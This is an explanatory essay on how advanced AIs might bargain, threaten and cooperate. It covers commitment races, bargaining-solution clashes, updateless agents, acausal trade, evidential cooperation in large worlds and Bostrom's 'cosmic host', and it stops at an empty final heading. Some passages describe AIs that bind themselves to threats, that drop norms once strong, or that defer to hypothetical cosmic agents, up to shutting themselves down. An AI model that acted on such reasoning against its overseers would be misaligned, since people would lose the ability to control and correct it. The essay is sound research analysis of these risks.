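Kokotajlo's argument applies to agents that choose acts entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care how its situation came about, for example whether someone created its current options out of malice.

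An agent that judges actions by their consequences will make a threat if it expects the victim to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to a credible threat when that is better than suffering the punishment. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards. Concern for reputation normally restrains both tendencies, since someone who hands over lunch money to a bully can expect more bullying. But the stakes may be too high, or reputation too unimportant, for this concern to restrain them.

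When two such agents meet, whichever binds itself first can largely control the other. In the 100-unit dispute, war is worth 48 to A and 32 to B. If A binds itself first and demands 67, B accepts the remaining 33 because war would get it only 32. If B binds itself first and demands 51, A accepts 49 for the same reason. Going first is therefore worth 18 units to either side, almost as much as the 20 units war would destroy.

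Which side goes "first" depends on what each knew when it chose, and time order is only a helpful metaphor. Suppose A starts running ten years before B and spends those years studying the kind of system B's makers are likely to build. A concludes that B will bind itself to demand 51. Soon after B starts, it does exactly that, without having thought about A. B has still gone first, because A knew of B's commitment when it chose, while B didn't know of A's. An agent can therefore lose because it learned something, and a careless agent can beat a careful one.

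The pressure to commit early grows when agents can predict one another. No agent can instantly work out everything that follows from what it knows, so each has to decide how long to think about game theory, and about what other programs will do, before it commits. Thinking longer would help it choose a better commitment, but it might also learn that the other side has already committed, and it would then give way. Other agents may also be modelling its thoughts and acting on what they find, which makes bluffing impossible. Agents that never exchange a signal would face this problem in its purest form.

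Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass, which makes a shared pot grow, or stop and take most of it. Both do well if they keep passing, but each would like to stop just before the other does. Similarly, agents would benefit as a group from learning more about the world and each other before they commit, but each gains by committing earlier.

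B could try to defend itself by refusing to learn what A has committed to. A's commitment can only influence B if B knows about it, so A gains nothing by committing if B is sure not to find out. But an agent that refuses to learn this has to act on its initial guesses about the other side, which is also a kind of commitment. If both agents refuse and each guesses that the other will yield, they still end up in conflict.

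Kokotajlo gives several reasons why threats and costly fights, which are fairly rare among people today, might be more common among advanced AIs. An AI could bind itself permanently just by altering its code, which no human can do, and he thinks it could more easily prove that it had done so. It might also be harder to retaliate against, and it might not care about its reputation if it doubts that it will meet other powerful agents. His claim about proof is the most doubtful, because it is hard to show which code is actually running. But a race to commit would be dangerous even without proof, because if one AI really has bound itself and another thinks it is bluffing, they will fight.

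### Two ideas of a fair share

Two AIs can end up at war even if neither wants to exploit anyone. In Kokotajlo's example, both think briefly about commitment races and then modify themselves to heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, under which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Many years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

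The two rules often agree, but they can differ if the parties value resources differently. Suppose A's utility is its share *x*, B's utility is the square root of its share, √(1 − *x*), and war is worth 0 to both. B needs four times the share to double its utility.

The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' utilities, here *x* × √(1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is two thirds. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. For either side, that maximum is the whole resource, with a utility of 1, so *x* = √(1 − *x*) and *x* is about 0.618.

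| Rule | A's share | B's share | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 61.8% | 38.2% | 0.618 | 0.618 |

If A insists on the Nash solution and B on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, A demands 66.7% and B demands 38.2%. Their demands total about 105%, so A and B fight. Yet the two solutions are close even by Nash's standard, because the product of utilities under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is less than 1% below the maximum.

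If the AIs had picked the opposite rules, A would have demanded 61.8% and B 33.3%, and they would have reached a peaceful deal with about 5% left over. Two AIs that chose a rule at random, without knowing whom they would meet, might therefore make compatible demands by luck. But an AI usually knows something about its own preferences. One that values every unit equally can expect the Nash solution to favour it against a more cautious opponent, and it may sincerely find the arguments for that solution more convincing.

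Kokotajlo thinks AIs could make even such an obvious mistake, because the pressure to commit early would lead them to do so much sooner than they otherwise should. When they commit, they might be less wise than people are now, at least in some relevant respects. He thinks solving bargaining might matter even more than giving AIs the right values, since an AI with good values could end up fighting AIs with other values across the multiverse. But he isn't certain that the problem is a big one, and he doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome.

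### When a risky demand is rational

An AI can risk a war without being hasty or confused about fairness. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, distinguishes strategies that are best in hindsight (*ex post*) from those that are best given what an agent believes when it chooses (*ex ante*). Costly conflict is always a mistake in hindsight, because both sides could have made a better deal. But agents must choose before they know what the other side will do, and the best choice under this uncertainty may carry a risk of war.

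Suppose that A and B can each demand either 40 or 60 of the 100 units. Demanding 40 is safe, because it is compatible with both of the other side's possible demands. An AI that demands 60 gets it if the other side yields by asking for only 40, but they fight if both demand 60. Let *p* be the probability that the other side yields, and *c* the value of conflict to the AI. The risky demand is better on average if

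60*p* + *c*(1 − *p*) > 40

which is the same as

*p* > (40 − *c*) ÷ (60 − *c*)

| Value of conflict | The risky demand pays if the other side yields with a probability above |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 2/3 |
| −100 | 7/8 |
| −1,000 | about 98% |

Suppose two AIs each value conflict at −100 and think there is a 90% chance that the other will yield. Demanding 60 is then worth 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 100 = 44 to each on average, which is better than a guaranteed 40. Both therefore demand 60 and end up with −100. Each calculated correctly but overestimated the chance that the other would yield.

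The danger is much smaller if both sides have accurate beliefs about each other. If conflict is worth −100 to both, then in the equilibrium where A and B behave alike, each demands 60 one time in eight, so they fight only one time in 64. Fearon would expect rational parties with the same information to agree on the odds. But A and B may never have observed a mind like the other's, and DiGiovanni points out that they need not start with the same assumptions about how such minds behave.

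AIs that would lose little from conflict are the most likely to risk it by making aggressive demands. If conflict is worth 30 to an AI, it should demand 60 as soon as it thinks the other side is more than one third likely to yield. DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, but he argues that nobody can be very confident that the risk of conflict would deter AIs with values unlike ours from trying to exploit others.

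He also warns against treating all failures to cooperate alike. He sees the Prisoner's Dilemma as a problem posed by nature, while bargaining problems are posed by the other agents. Greater capabilities, such as the ability to read each other's code, help agents solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. In bargaining, better ways to make binding promises let A and B keep a deal, but also let them lock in demands that make a deal impossible.

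### Commitments with exceptions

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with conflict between powerful AIs, gives a similar example in a research agenda from April 2026. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, and neither can quickly verify what the other has done. Each might lock in the demand before finding out that the other has done the same.

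One apparent solution is for each AI to demand 60 unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. However, an AI might keep its demand unconditional if it suspects the other would exploit this exception by making a high demand.

To see how this could be rational, suppose conflict is worth 0 to A. A believes that 80% of the agents it might meet would adapt to whatever they expect A to do, and that the other 20% would demand 60 regardless. If A demands 60 unconditionally, the adaptable agents yield and A fights the rest, so it gets 0.8 × 60 = 48 on average. If A includes the exception, the adaptable agents commit to demanding 60 because they know A will back down, so A gets 40 whichever agent it meets. The exception prevents every conflict but lowers A's average payoff by 8.

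If B has the same beliefs about A, neither includes the exception, and they fight. The result would be different if conflict were worth −100 to them, because the unconditional demand would then be worth only 28. It would also be different if either thought fewer than two thirds of its possible counterparts were adaptable. Aggressive commitments appeal only to agents that expect most others to give in, so a reputation for refusing unfair offers might discourage such commitments.

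Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested a less exploitable exception, which DiGiovanni discusses. Each side starts with the split it considers fair. If the demands clash, each side proposes a series of alternatives that are all worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. In the fair-share example, A would never offer B more than 33.3%, and B would never offer A more than 61.8%. They could settle just below those figures and waste a little over 5% of the resource. Neither would gain from having the more demanding idea of fairness, and both would be far better off than in a war.

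DiGiovanni thinks this would work if both sides agreed to the procedure, but one of them might not. Suppose B doesn't mind war very much and is confident that A will back down without the procedure. B may reason that if it agrees, A will know that the worst outcome has been ruled out and will demand more. B therefore refuses. A could promise not to raise its demand, but B would have to verify how A would have behaved if A had expected B to refuse, which is probably harder than checking most promises.

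### Why updateless agents could still collide

A UDT agent doesn't seem to need to commit early. It can wait until a dispute arises and then keep whatever commitment a wiser version of its past self would have wanted to make. DiGiovanni grants that this could prevent commitments that are bad only because the agent overlooked something, provided others can verify that it decides this way. For example, an AI that had committed to the Nash solution only because it had never heard of the alternative could still consider the alternative.

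But an updateless agent will also disregard information, including the other side's demands, if acting on it would have weakened its bargaining position. In the example with 80% adaptable agents, A's initial beliefs favour demanding 60 whatever happens. If A is updateless, it will stick to this policy even after verifying that B is doing the same. A CDT agent that hadn't bound itself would take the 40. Two updateless agents are therefore back in a game of Chicken where both must choose without responding to the other's choice, and they may base their choices on different initial beliefs.

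*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) argues that the more an agent lets its actions depend on what it learns, the better it can respond to its situation, but the more easily others can exploit its responses. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that a rational agent should never have to fear information. He argued that an updateless agent can learn anything without being harmed, because it responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted.

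Soto agrees that such an agent can learn whatever it likes. His concern is how it should decide in advance which facts may influence its actions. He thinks no rule for this works for every set of beliefs, so agents that start with different beliefs may settle on policies that clash. This seems to answer Yudkowsky's objection, because two agents can each be perfectly consistent over time and still make incompatible demands.

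Another commenter suggested a compromise in which an agent is updateless about what it observes but always takes into account what it works out by thinking. The agent would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, which should make a commitment race much less urgent. Soto replied that this would be safe if all other agents did the same, but that some might not give up the apparent benefits of exploiting agents that follow this policy. He thinks almost all deliberation is probably safe in practice, though this depends on the values and habits of thought that agents happen to have.

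### A delay before commitments bind

Agents could also agree to slow down their commitments. They could make all commitments through a shared registry, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records the order in which they arrive. Each commitment would become binding only after a fixed delay, and the agent that made it could withdraw it until then. In the game of Chicken, this would be like giving a driver who has thrown out the steering wheel one chance to get it back.

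This "boomerang" protocol could work as follows, with a delay of one minute:

1. A registers a demand for 60. One second later, before it has seen A's demand, B registers a demand for 60 too.
2. Both notice the clash during the delay. Each sends the registry a sealed decision on whether to withdraw.
3. Only B, whose commitment becomes binding later, may make its decision depend on A's. It chooses to withdraw if A doesn't.
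4. A expects this and stands firm. After the delay, both reveal their decisions, and A gets 60 while B gets 40.

Without further rules, each agent would try to end its own delay before the other did, or to be the first to reveal that it won't withdraw. The protocol therefore gives every commitment the same delay and lets anyone who learns a sealed decision too soon cancel the commitment.

The agents would still race to register first. This race is less dangerous than the original because the loser gets 40 instead of a war, but it still rewards agents for acting before they have thought much. B might also stand firm despite registering second, perhaps to build a reputation for never yielding or because it expects A to back down.

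The biggest difficulty may be getting everyone to use the registry. An AI can ignore these rules if it can bind itself convincingly in some other way, for example by building a machine that others can inspect. A registry would have to become so widely accepted that commitments outside it were much harder to make or less credible. This is conceivable among rival projects on Earth, especially if they agree on it before any of them knows who will be strongest.

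Distance makes the protocol harder to use, because the delay has to be long enough for each side to hear of the other's commitment and respond. On Earth this could take well under a second, but between distant civilisations it might take thousands of years. Whichever civilisation was closer to the registry would also have a head start. Agents that never exchange a signal could not use a registry.

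### Would better reasoning prevent the race?

The 2022 post *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference*, by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, lists two ways AGIs could fail to avoid conflict. There may be no outcome that all of them prefer to fighting. Or they may be capable enough to get into a conflict that harms them, but not capable enough to avoid it. A commitment race could cause the second kind of failure, because an AI might be able to bind itself permanently well before it is good at judging which commitments are wise.

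*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) accepts that two sides that commit before checking what the other has done can end up bound to destroy each other, but disputes that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) would be under so much time pressure. This doubt is reasonable for AIs on Earth, because they can agree to wait if they are in contact and can see that neither has committed yet. It is less reassuring for agents that only predict each other, because neither can observe that the other is still undecided.

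Optimists also often suggest that every AI should commit to a fair demand. DiGiovanni argues that this fully solves the problem only if nearly all agents powerful enough to matter do the same, or if the rest will adapt to those that do. He sees no strong reason to expect either. An agent that commits unconditionally to a fair demand so that nobody can exploit it should not be very confident that its counterpart hasn't used similar logic to commit unconditionally to a greedy one.

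He also does not expect all highly capable agents to bargain in the same way. Capable agents can be expected to find the most effective method for many problems, but how well a bargaining method works depends on whom an agent deals with, and AIs with different histories may have learned from dealing with different counterparts. Even two agents with the same decision theory might model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. If so, one agent's choice to be fair would do little to ensure that the other was fair too.

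Soto raises a related doubt about relying on greater intelligence. Some tasks, such as beating a human at the board game Go, don't get harder as an AI improves, so a sufficiently capable AI will succeed at them. But improving doesn't make it easier for an AI to beat a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing against a copy. Smarter agents can find more reliable ways to coordinate, but also cleverer ways to get a little more for themselves. It is unclear which of these abilities grows faster, and the comparison with Go doesn't settle it, since every game of Go has a loser, while both sides can gain from avoiding a war.

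DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. Fair demands are less risky than greedy ones because a wider range of agents will accept them, and he notes that evolution tends to favour a taste for symmetric ideas of fairness. But he thinks people rule out conflict too confidently. AIs could become powerful enough to enter high-stakes negotiations before they are very good at bargaining, and their designers could make bad choices for them. For example, designers might train an AI to make fair demands without a safeguard for when its counterpart has a different idea of what is fair.

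## The view that they would cooperate even without contact

Commitment races are especially hard to prevent between agents that can only predict each other, but prediction might also help these agents cooperate. Each controls resources that the other may care about. If A wants animals to live happily everywhere and B wants beautiful paperclips everywhere, each could use a small part of its own region for what the other values. Both might then be better off than if they had ignored each other.

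Two main proposals explain how agents could cooperate without contact. In acausal trade, each agent models the other and makes its help depend on what it predicts the other will do. In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), an agent promotes distant agents' values because its choice to do so is evidence that similar agents will do the same. The proposals rest on different assumptions, so a superintelligence could reject one and act on the other.

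### Trade by mutual prediction

The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses the example of animals and paperclips in *Acausal normalcy* (2023). A trade between A and B would go roughly like this:

1. A works out which civilisations are likely to exist elsewhere, and concludes that one of them, B, values paperclips and cares whether A's region contains any.
2. A predicts that B is reasoning about A in the same way.
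3. A adopts the policy of making paperclips if, and only if, it predicts that B will look after animals in return.
4. B predicts this policy. If the paperclips are worth more to B than looking after the animals would cost, B adopts the matching policy.
5. Both do their part, though neither ever sees the result.

Cooperating without contact requires each agent to know enough about the other to predict its policy, including how that policy responds to its own. Both must care about events they will never observe and settle on the same deal out of the many that would benefit them. Each also needs a reason to do its part when the other can't check. An EDT, UDT or FDT agent can have one, because if it were going to withhold its part, the other would probably have predicted that and withheld too.

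In the usual story, A simulates B, which is simulating A, and so on without end. Critch thinks proofs would do the job with much less computation. Suppose that each of several civilisations will keep a norm if it can prove a certain conditional: if it is provable that they all keep the norm, then they all do keep it. A result called Payor's lemma shows that this is enough for all of them to keep it:

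1. If they all keep the norm, the conditional is true, because its second half is true.
2. So if it is provable that they all keep the norm, the conditional is provable as well.
3. Each civilisation would then find that proof and keep the norm. Hence, if it is provable that they all keep the norm, they do.
4. Step 3 has just proved the conditional.
5. Each civilisation can find this proof, so they all keep the norm.

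The argument is shorter than the one for FairBot and doesn't need Löb's theorem, but it takes as given the rule each civilisation uses to decide. A and B can't show each other their code, as rivals on Earth could, so A has to guess B's rule from general facts about which minds are likely to exist. If no real civilisation decides the way A imagines B does, A's proof about B is no use, even if it is valid.

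### Cooperation through similar reasoning

ECL doesn't require a model of any particular partner. Oesterheld bases it on a game that Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply without talking to each other. A player who replies "C" gives each of the other players $2, and a player who replies "D" gets $5. The letter also says that Hofstadter chose the players because they reason alike.

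Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by replying D. If all players reason this way, each gets $5, but if all reply C, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. Hofstadter argued that if reasoning leads one player to C, it will lead the others to C too, since they reason the same way. He called this superrationality.

Oesterheld thinks people on Earth are rarely in this position, partly because they usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. In one of his examples, a postal worker who predicts the replies almost perfectly tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. She can then learn almost nothing new about the others from her own reply, so she defects. The others hear similar news and defect too. Everyone would have done better if all had resolved to cooperate regardless of what they were told, which is how an updateless agent behaves.

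Civilisations that can never observe each other have no postal worker. This is why Oesterheld applies the idea to a very large universe or a multiverse:

1. The world contains a vast number of agents with different values.
2. Some of them care about what happens far away, including in regions they can't affect.
3. An agent can sometimes do much more for others' values than it gives up of its own. For example, an agent that cares only about suffering, and has already eliminated nearly all of it nearby, might be able to add either 1 unit to its own values or 100 units to the values of others who want art and science.
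4. Some distant agents face similar choices and decide in a similar way, so the agent's choice to help is evidence that they will help too.
5. Some of their help goes to the agent's own values. The agent should help if it expects this to be worth more than the cost.

Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, describe ECL as potentially a crucial consideration for anyone who wants to do as much good as possible. Unlike trade, ECL doesn't require that the agents who are helped be able to repay the helper. Their companion piece, *ECL Potential Objections and FAQ*, considers a case where Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Charlie's, and Charlie's about Alice's. It tentatively advises Alice to help Charlie, the agent whose choice is evidence about her own. If Bob follows the same rule, he helps Alice. If Alice helped Bob instead, the corresponding choice for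 Bob would be to help Charlie, and Alice would get nothing from Bob.

### When helping is worth the cost

Suppose that helping costs an agent *c*, and that choosing to help raises by *d* the chance that each of *n* others gives its values *b*. The agent should help when

*n* × *d* × *b* > *c*

In Hofstadter's game, *n* is 19, *b* is $2 and *c* is $5, so a player should cooperate if doing so raises the chance that each of the others cooperates by more than about 13 percentage points. The table uses the same *b* and *c* and varies the rest.

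| Other agents (*n*) | Rise in each one's chance of helping (*d*) | Expected gain | Worth a cost of $5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 100 points | $38 | yes |
| 19 | 10 points | $3.80 | no |
| 1 billion | 1 point | $20 million | yes |
| 1 billion | one in a billion | $2 | no |
| any number | 0 | $0 | no |

Each time *d* halves, the agent needs twice as many potential helpers to justify the same sacrifice. If *d* is zero, no number is enough. Oesterheld uses figures like those in the third row to argue that weak correlations can be enough. Even if 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us at all, raising the chance of cooperation by one percentage point for each of a billion others would mean 10 million more cooperators.

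However, *b* may shrink as *n* grows. The $2 in Hofstadter's game reaches every player at once, but a civilisation that helps distant value systems has to divide its resources among them. If each helper provides a total benefit of *B*, split evenly among *n* value systems, then *b* is *B* ÷ *n* and the condition becomes *d* × *B* > *c*, which doesn't depend on the size of the universe. If *d* is 1 percentage point, *B* would have to be more than 100 times *c*.

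An agent has a stronger case for helping if many others share its values, because more of the help then goes to those values. Chi and Aldred give an example with a million agents, 10,000 of whom share our values. Each can take $1 for its own values or split $3 evenly among all million agents. Our choosing either option raises the chance that another agent chooses it too, by 0.2 points if that agent shares our values and by 0.1 points if it doesn't.

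- If we take the dollar, our values gain $1 directly and about $20 from like-minded agents who do the same, or $21 in total.
- If we share, 3 cents of each $3 gift goes to our values. We gain those 3 cents from our own gift, about 60 cents from like-minded agents and $29.70 from the 990,000 others, or about $30 in total.

Sharing is better here, but taking the dollar would be better if our influence over agents with other values fell below about 0.07 points. The totals would not change, however, if both kinds of influence were 1,000 times weaker and there were 1,000 times as many agents of each sort. So the size of *d* matters less than whether agents with other values reason nearly as much like us as agents who share our values do.

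A small *d* can also mean different things. Oesterheld imagines a box of a million balls, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. The box almost certainly contains roughly a thousand blue balls. Similarly, many weak and independent links would make it nearly certain that some distant agents help. If there is instead a 1 in 1,000 chance that all the balls are blue, and otherwise none are, the expected number is the same but the box most likely contains no blue balls. Doubts about whether correlation gives any reason to act are all-or-nothing in this way, and a large universe does not remove them.

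### Choosing a compromise between values

If all these agents decide to help one another, they still need to know whose values to promote and how much. Oesterheld starts with a symmetrical case in which all the agents' choices are perfectly correlated. Each can produce some amount for its own values, or an amount *b* for the values of each of *k* randomly chosen others. If one agent helps, the others do too, and it can expect help from *k* of them on average. It should therefore help, giving its own values no priority, whenever *k* × *b* is more than it could produce for itself.

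For less simple cases, he proposes that everyone maximise the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' utilities. A theorem published by the economist John Harsanyi in 1955 supports using a weighted sum. If a compromise assigns utilities to outcomes in the standard way, and ranks one option above another only if someone prefers it, the compromise must be equivalent to some weighted sum. Distant regions don't interact, so each agent can usually work on its own region without knowing what the others are doing. An exception would be an agent that wants at least one proof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere, since a second proof would be worthless to it.

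Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. In one of Oesterheld's examples, three players own cakes of two flavours and can send each other pieces, but can't talk.

| Player | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake | Owns at first | Owns after one possible exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla (worth 3) | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla (worth 5) |
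| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 vanilla (worth 3) | 1 strawberry (worth 4) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry (worth 1) | 2 vanilla (worth 2) |

This exchange benefits everyone. But if the players maximised the sum of these values, both strawberry cakes would go to player 2 and all four vanilla cakes to player 1, so player 3 would do better by staying out. The numbers are also partly arbitrary. Multiplying both of player 2's values by 100 would not change her preferences, but maximising the sum would then give her every cake.

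Distant agents therefore have a bargaining problem too, and they have to solve it without exchanging offers. Oesterheld argues that they should weigh everyone's values impartially, because agents that favour their own values leave some gains from trade unused, though he has no formal proof that this always happens. If the agents picked different weights, they would lose only some of the possible gains, because they can't fight each other.

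### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom thinks a cosmic host probably exists, because there are several independent ways it could. Our world might be a simulation, in which case there is at least one simulator. The universe might be infinite, or so large that many advanced civilisations are statistically likely. There might be other universes, or supernatural beings. Superintelligences that humans build could also become members of the host. The consequences for an AI differ greatly between these possibilities, since a simulator could switch it off, while a civilisation too distant for light to travel between them could not affect it directly.

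The members of the host might come to share norms through convergence or coordination. They might converge because sufficiently wise beings end up wanting the same things, or because societies with AI advisers and the ability to redesign themselves drift towards similar arrangements. Bostrom also suggests that when civilisations fail to give their AIs the goals they intended, nearly all of those AIs might go wrong in the same direction. Members might also coordinate, either through contact or by modelling one another. For instance, one member may want humans to act in a certain way because it expects another member to model them and adjust its conduct accordingly.

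He gives prudential and moral reasons for respecting such norms. How the host treats us, or the things we care about, may depend on whether we follow them. Morality might also consist partly of these norms. Even if it doesn't, newcomers can owe some deference to those already there, as a traveller in a shared sleeping compartment should leave the window open if the others ask. And if moral truths exist independently of anyone's wishes, beings that know far more than we do about everything else probably know more about these truths too.

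Bostrom concludes that humans should design any superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen". It would cooperate broadly, pursue its own goals within limits, and help settle conflicts among the host's members if it could do so competently. It wouldn't insist on its makers' idea of how much say each party deserves, whether that is one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of energy. He recommends humility and considers it arrogant to insist that human norms prevail at all costs. At the extreme, an AI fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist.

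The advice could depart far from human interests. Bostrom suggests that the host might want humans to align AI successfully, because human values are fairly easy to satisfy and an AI with such values would make a better neighbour. But he also considers a host made up mostly of misaligned AIs that share a single goal. That host might prefer humans to fail at alignment in the same way. Building an AI willing to cooperate with many kinds of agent is much less risky than building one that serves whatever the host turns out to want.

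It is also unclear how much designers would need to do. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence would presumably see for itself any prudential reasons to follow cosmic norms. Design matters more if compliance requires moral motivation, which a superintelligence might lack. It could also matter if the prudential reasons depend on ignorance. People behind a veil of ignorance, who don't know what position they will occupy, have selfish reasons to choose fair rules, but may lose those reasons once they find out. A superintelligence could likewise discover that it is in a strong position and no longer needs the norms. It might then stop following them unless its makers had already given it a lasting reason to continue.

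### Critch's case for ordinary norms

Critch thinks that looking for individual trading partners is inefficient, because a civilisation could instead work out what a great many others would value and do that. Civilisations also influence which norms prevail, for example by refusing to take part in certain kinds of trade. He compares the process to moral philosophy, in which people consider which rules others would also endorse after reflection.

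Critch's main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Under such a norm, an alien civilisation would need our consent in some form before visiting Earth or filling our surroundings with copies of itself. He expects wide agreement on these norms because living and thinking beings need boundaries to exist and function. Boundaries are also easy to notice, so each civilisation can expect others to think of the same rule. Agreement on boundaries seems more plausible than agreement on a detailed set of values, but he leaves a full argument to later work.

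Wei Dai objected in the comments that civilisations might instead work out their ultimate goals and merge them into a single utility function. He added that most participants might be AIs that other civilisations created by accident, which would make their shared norms even harder to predict. Critch replied that merging also depends on boundaries, because the parties must decide whether to add or multiply their utilities, and each must guard against a partner that exaggerates its preferences to get a larger share. Critch is right that a merger needs such rules, but humans might not recognise them as respect for boundaries.

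Critch points out that humans often break his norms, and he strongly suspects that AIs wouldn't automatically discover and obey them, and he doesn't offer them as a way to make AI safe. But he does think the norms are unlikely to require a species to give up its own existence, because most species that exist want to go on existing and would be unlikely to agree to such a rule. It would be strange for norms formed this way to produce Bostrom's AI that shuts itself down to please the host.

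### How much would unlike minds correlate?

The benefits of ECL depend on whether agents with different values reason alike. Oesterheld argues that they can, since agents with any set of goals could use the same decision theory. He also considers whether some might be negatively correlated with us, so that our cooperation would make theirs less likely. Among *n* agents that each either cooperate or defect, the average covariance between pairs can be as high as 1/4 but can't be lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is about −0.00000025 for a million agents. Strong negative correlation across a large group is therefore impossible, though this doesn't show that the positive correlation is large.

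Evolution gives little reason to expect minds elsewhere to resemble ours. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argued in 2007 that evolution doesn't tend to produce human-like intelligence. Dolphins and octopuses have never built radio telescopes because they cope well with their surroundings without them. An alien species could be just as well adapted and never consider what its choices imply about others. Rationality doesn't determine what an agent will want, either. Gallow (2024) modelled agents with randomly drawn preferences and found only weak tendencies towards common intermediate goals.

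These points count against Bostrom's hopes of convergence more than against ECL. ECL requires only that some agents, however atypical, think about large worlds and decision theory in much the way we do, and a large enough universe should contain many of them. But if nearly all of those agents also share our values, there is little to gain from cooperating with anyone else, as Chi and Aldred's example shows.

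Differences in what agents can do may be just as serious as differences in how they think. Distant civilisations have no ready-made option to "cooperate", and two agents may disagree about what counts as doing nothing. The FAQ mentions unpublished work arguing that this problem alone makes ECL irrelevant. It replies that agents could all face the same abstract choice of whether to commit to benefiting the combined values of everyone who practises ECL. The reply is reasonable if many agents would think of that commitment, can make it, and are in similar positions when they decide, but they would still have to work out how much weight to give each agent's values.

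Knowledge can also break the link, as it did for the player who listened to the postal worker. A distant superintelligence might know so much about early civilisations that it regards our choices as settled facts. Its own decision would then give it no evidence about ours, so it would have no reason of this kind to help us. Updatelessness might fix this, but only if the superintelligence still acts on the policy it would have chosen before it learned so much. An AI that starts with plain EDT may therefore lose its reasons for acausal cooperation as it becomes better informed.

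### Unknown norms and a divided host

Humility towards cosmic norms is of little practical use to an AI that can't find out what they are. A superintelligence would reason better than we do, but reasoning alone may not reveal whether other civilisations exist or what they want. It may need observations that no telescope can provide. Critch suggests that the norms can't be too obscure, since nearly everyone would prefer norms they could discover in time to follow them. This is plausible, because a rule that nobody can infer can't coordinate agents who never communicate. Any norms that arise among such agents must therefore be fairly simple.

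But the simple norms that civilisations might well converge on, such as avoiding irreversible destruction or giving some weight to the interests of others, would leave a lot undecided. They wouldn't determine which foreign values an AI should support, or how many of its galaxies it should devote to them. A cautious designer could have an AI give cosmic norms very little weight at first, and more if it found evidence about their content. This would limit the damage if the host turned out not to exist.

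There may also be no single host to obey. Bostrom accepts that its members might work at cross-purposes, but replies that parties at war can still both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to end the fighting, so a divided host could still favour common norms. This argument holds for some human wars, but it fails when one side expects to win or when the two sides want different arbitrators. A and B had the same disagreement over which rule to use for dividing their gains.

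Many advanced civilisations might have no interest in joining. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed in 2018 that some may lie dormant for billions of years until the universe is cooler and computation more efficient. They might wake up with no attachment to what the others had agreed in the meantime. John Smart (2012) suggested that advanced civilisations turn inwards and avoid sending messages because doing so would make younger civilisations more alike. If only a small minority of civilisations want to influence others, their preferences are a poor guide to what civilisations as a whole would endorse. Following those preferences could still be prudent, but the moral case for deference would be weaker.

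### The CDT agent's reply

A CDT agent can accept all the facts about large universes and similar minds and still refuse to help. Its actions can't causally affect regions it can't reach, so by its reasoning, helping distant values would use up resources and gain it nothing. CDT is also a respectable position. In the survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as CDT recommends, and about 20% favoured taking one.

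CDT agents that expect to face good predictors have a reason to change how they make decisions, but this doesn't lead them to ECL. Suppose someone will copy an agent tonight and have the copies play Hofstadter's game tomorrow. If the agent binds itself today to cooperate in the game, it causes all the copies to cooperate. It can't cause a civilisation that already exists beyond its reach to cooperate, because that civilisation's reasoning doesn't descend from its own. Oesterheld notes a partial exception if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, since an agent can causally influence the branches that later split off from its own.

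Philosophers have also suggested that an agent should hedge between decision theories. MacAskill and colleagues (2021) argue that we should often act on EDT even if we think it is probably wrong, because much more is at stake if it is right. Suppose an agent gives CDT a 95% chance of being correct and EDT a 5% chance. Helping loses the agent 1 unit if CDT is correct and brings a net gain of 100 if EDT is. The expected value of helping is then 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 1 = 4.05. This assumes that the agent can compare stakes across theories and treats its own decision theory as open to doubt. The FAQ concedes that for someone nearly certain of CDT, following the argument would amount to betting on a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

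A superintelligence built to follow CDT without any such doubts would therefore ignore ECL, however intelligent it was. An early AI's decision theory matters more for ECL than for cooperation between programs that read each other's code, because CDT agents can also cooperate that way.

The FAQ therefore recommends trying to make powerful AIs engage in ECL, even if they do not share human values. One reason to do this early is that the AIs, or the people in charge of them, might later refuse to consider it. Trying might be worthwhile even for civilisations that fail, because it would be evidence that others were trying too, and some of those would succeed. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden treats futures with aligned and misaligned AI separately, and argues that ECL should also make people care more about one another's values today. He estimates that ECL makes work on AIs that benefit other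 value systems 1.5 to 10 times as valuable. These figures are guesses, and the benefit has to be weighed against the chance that the work would draw effort away from alignment.

### Threats through the same channel

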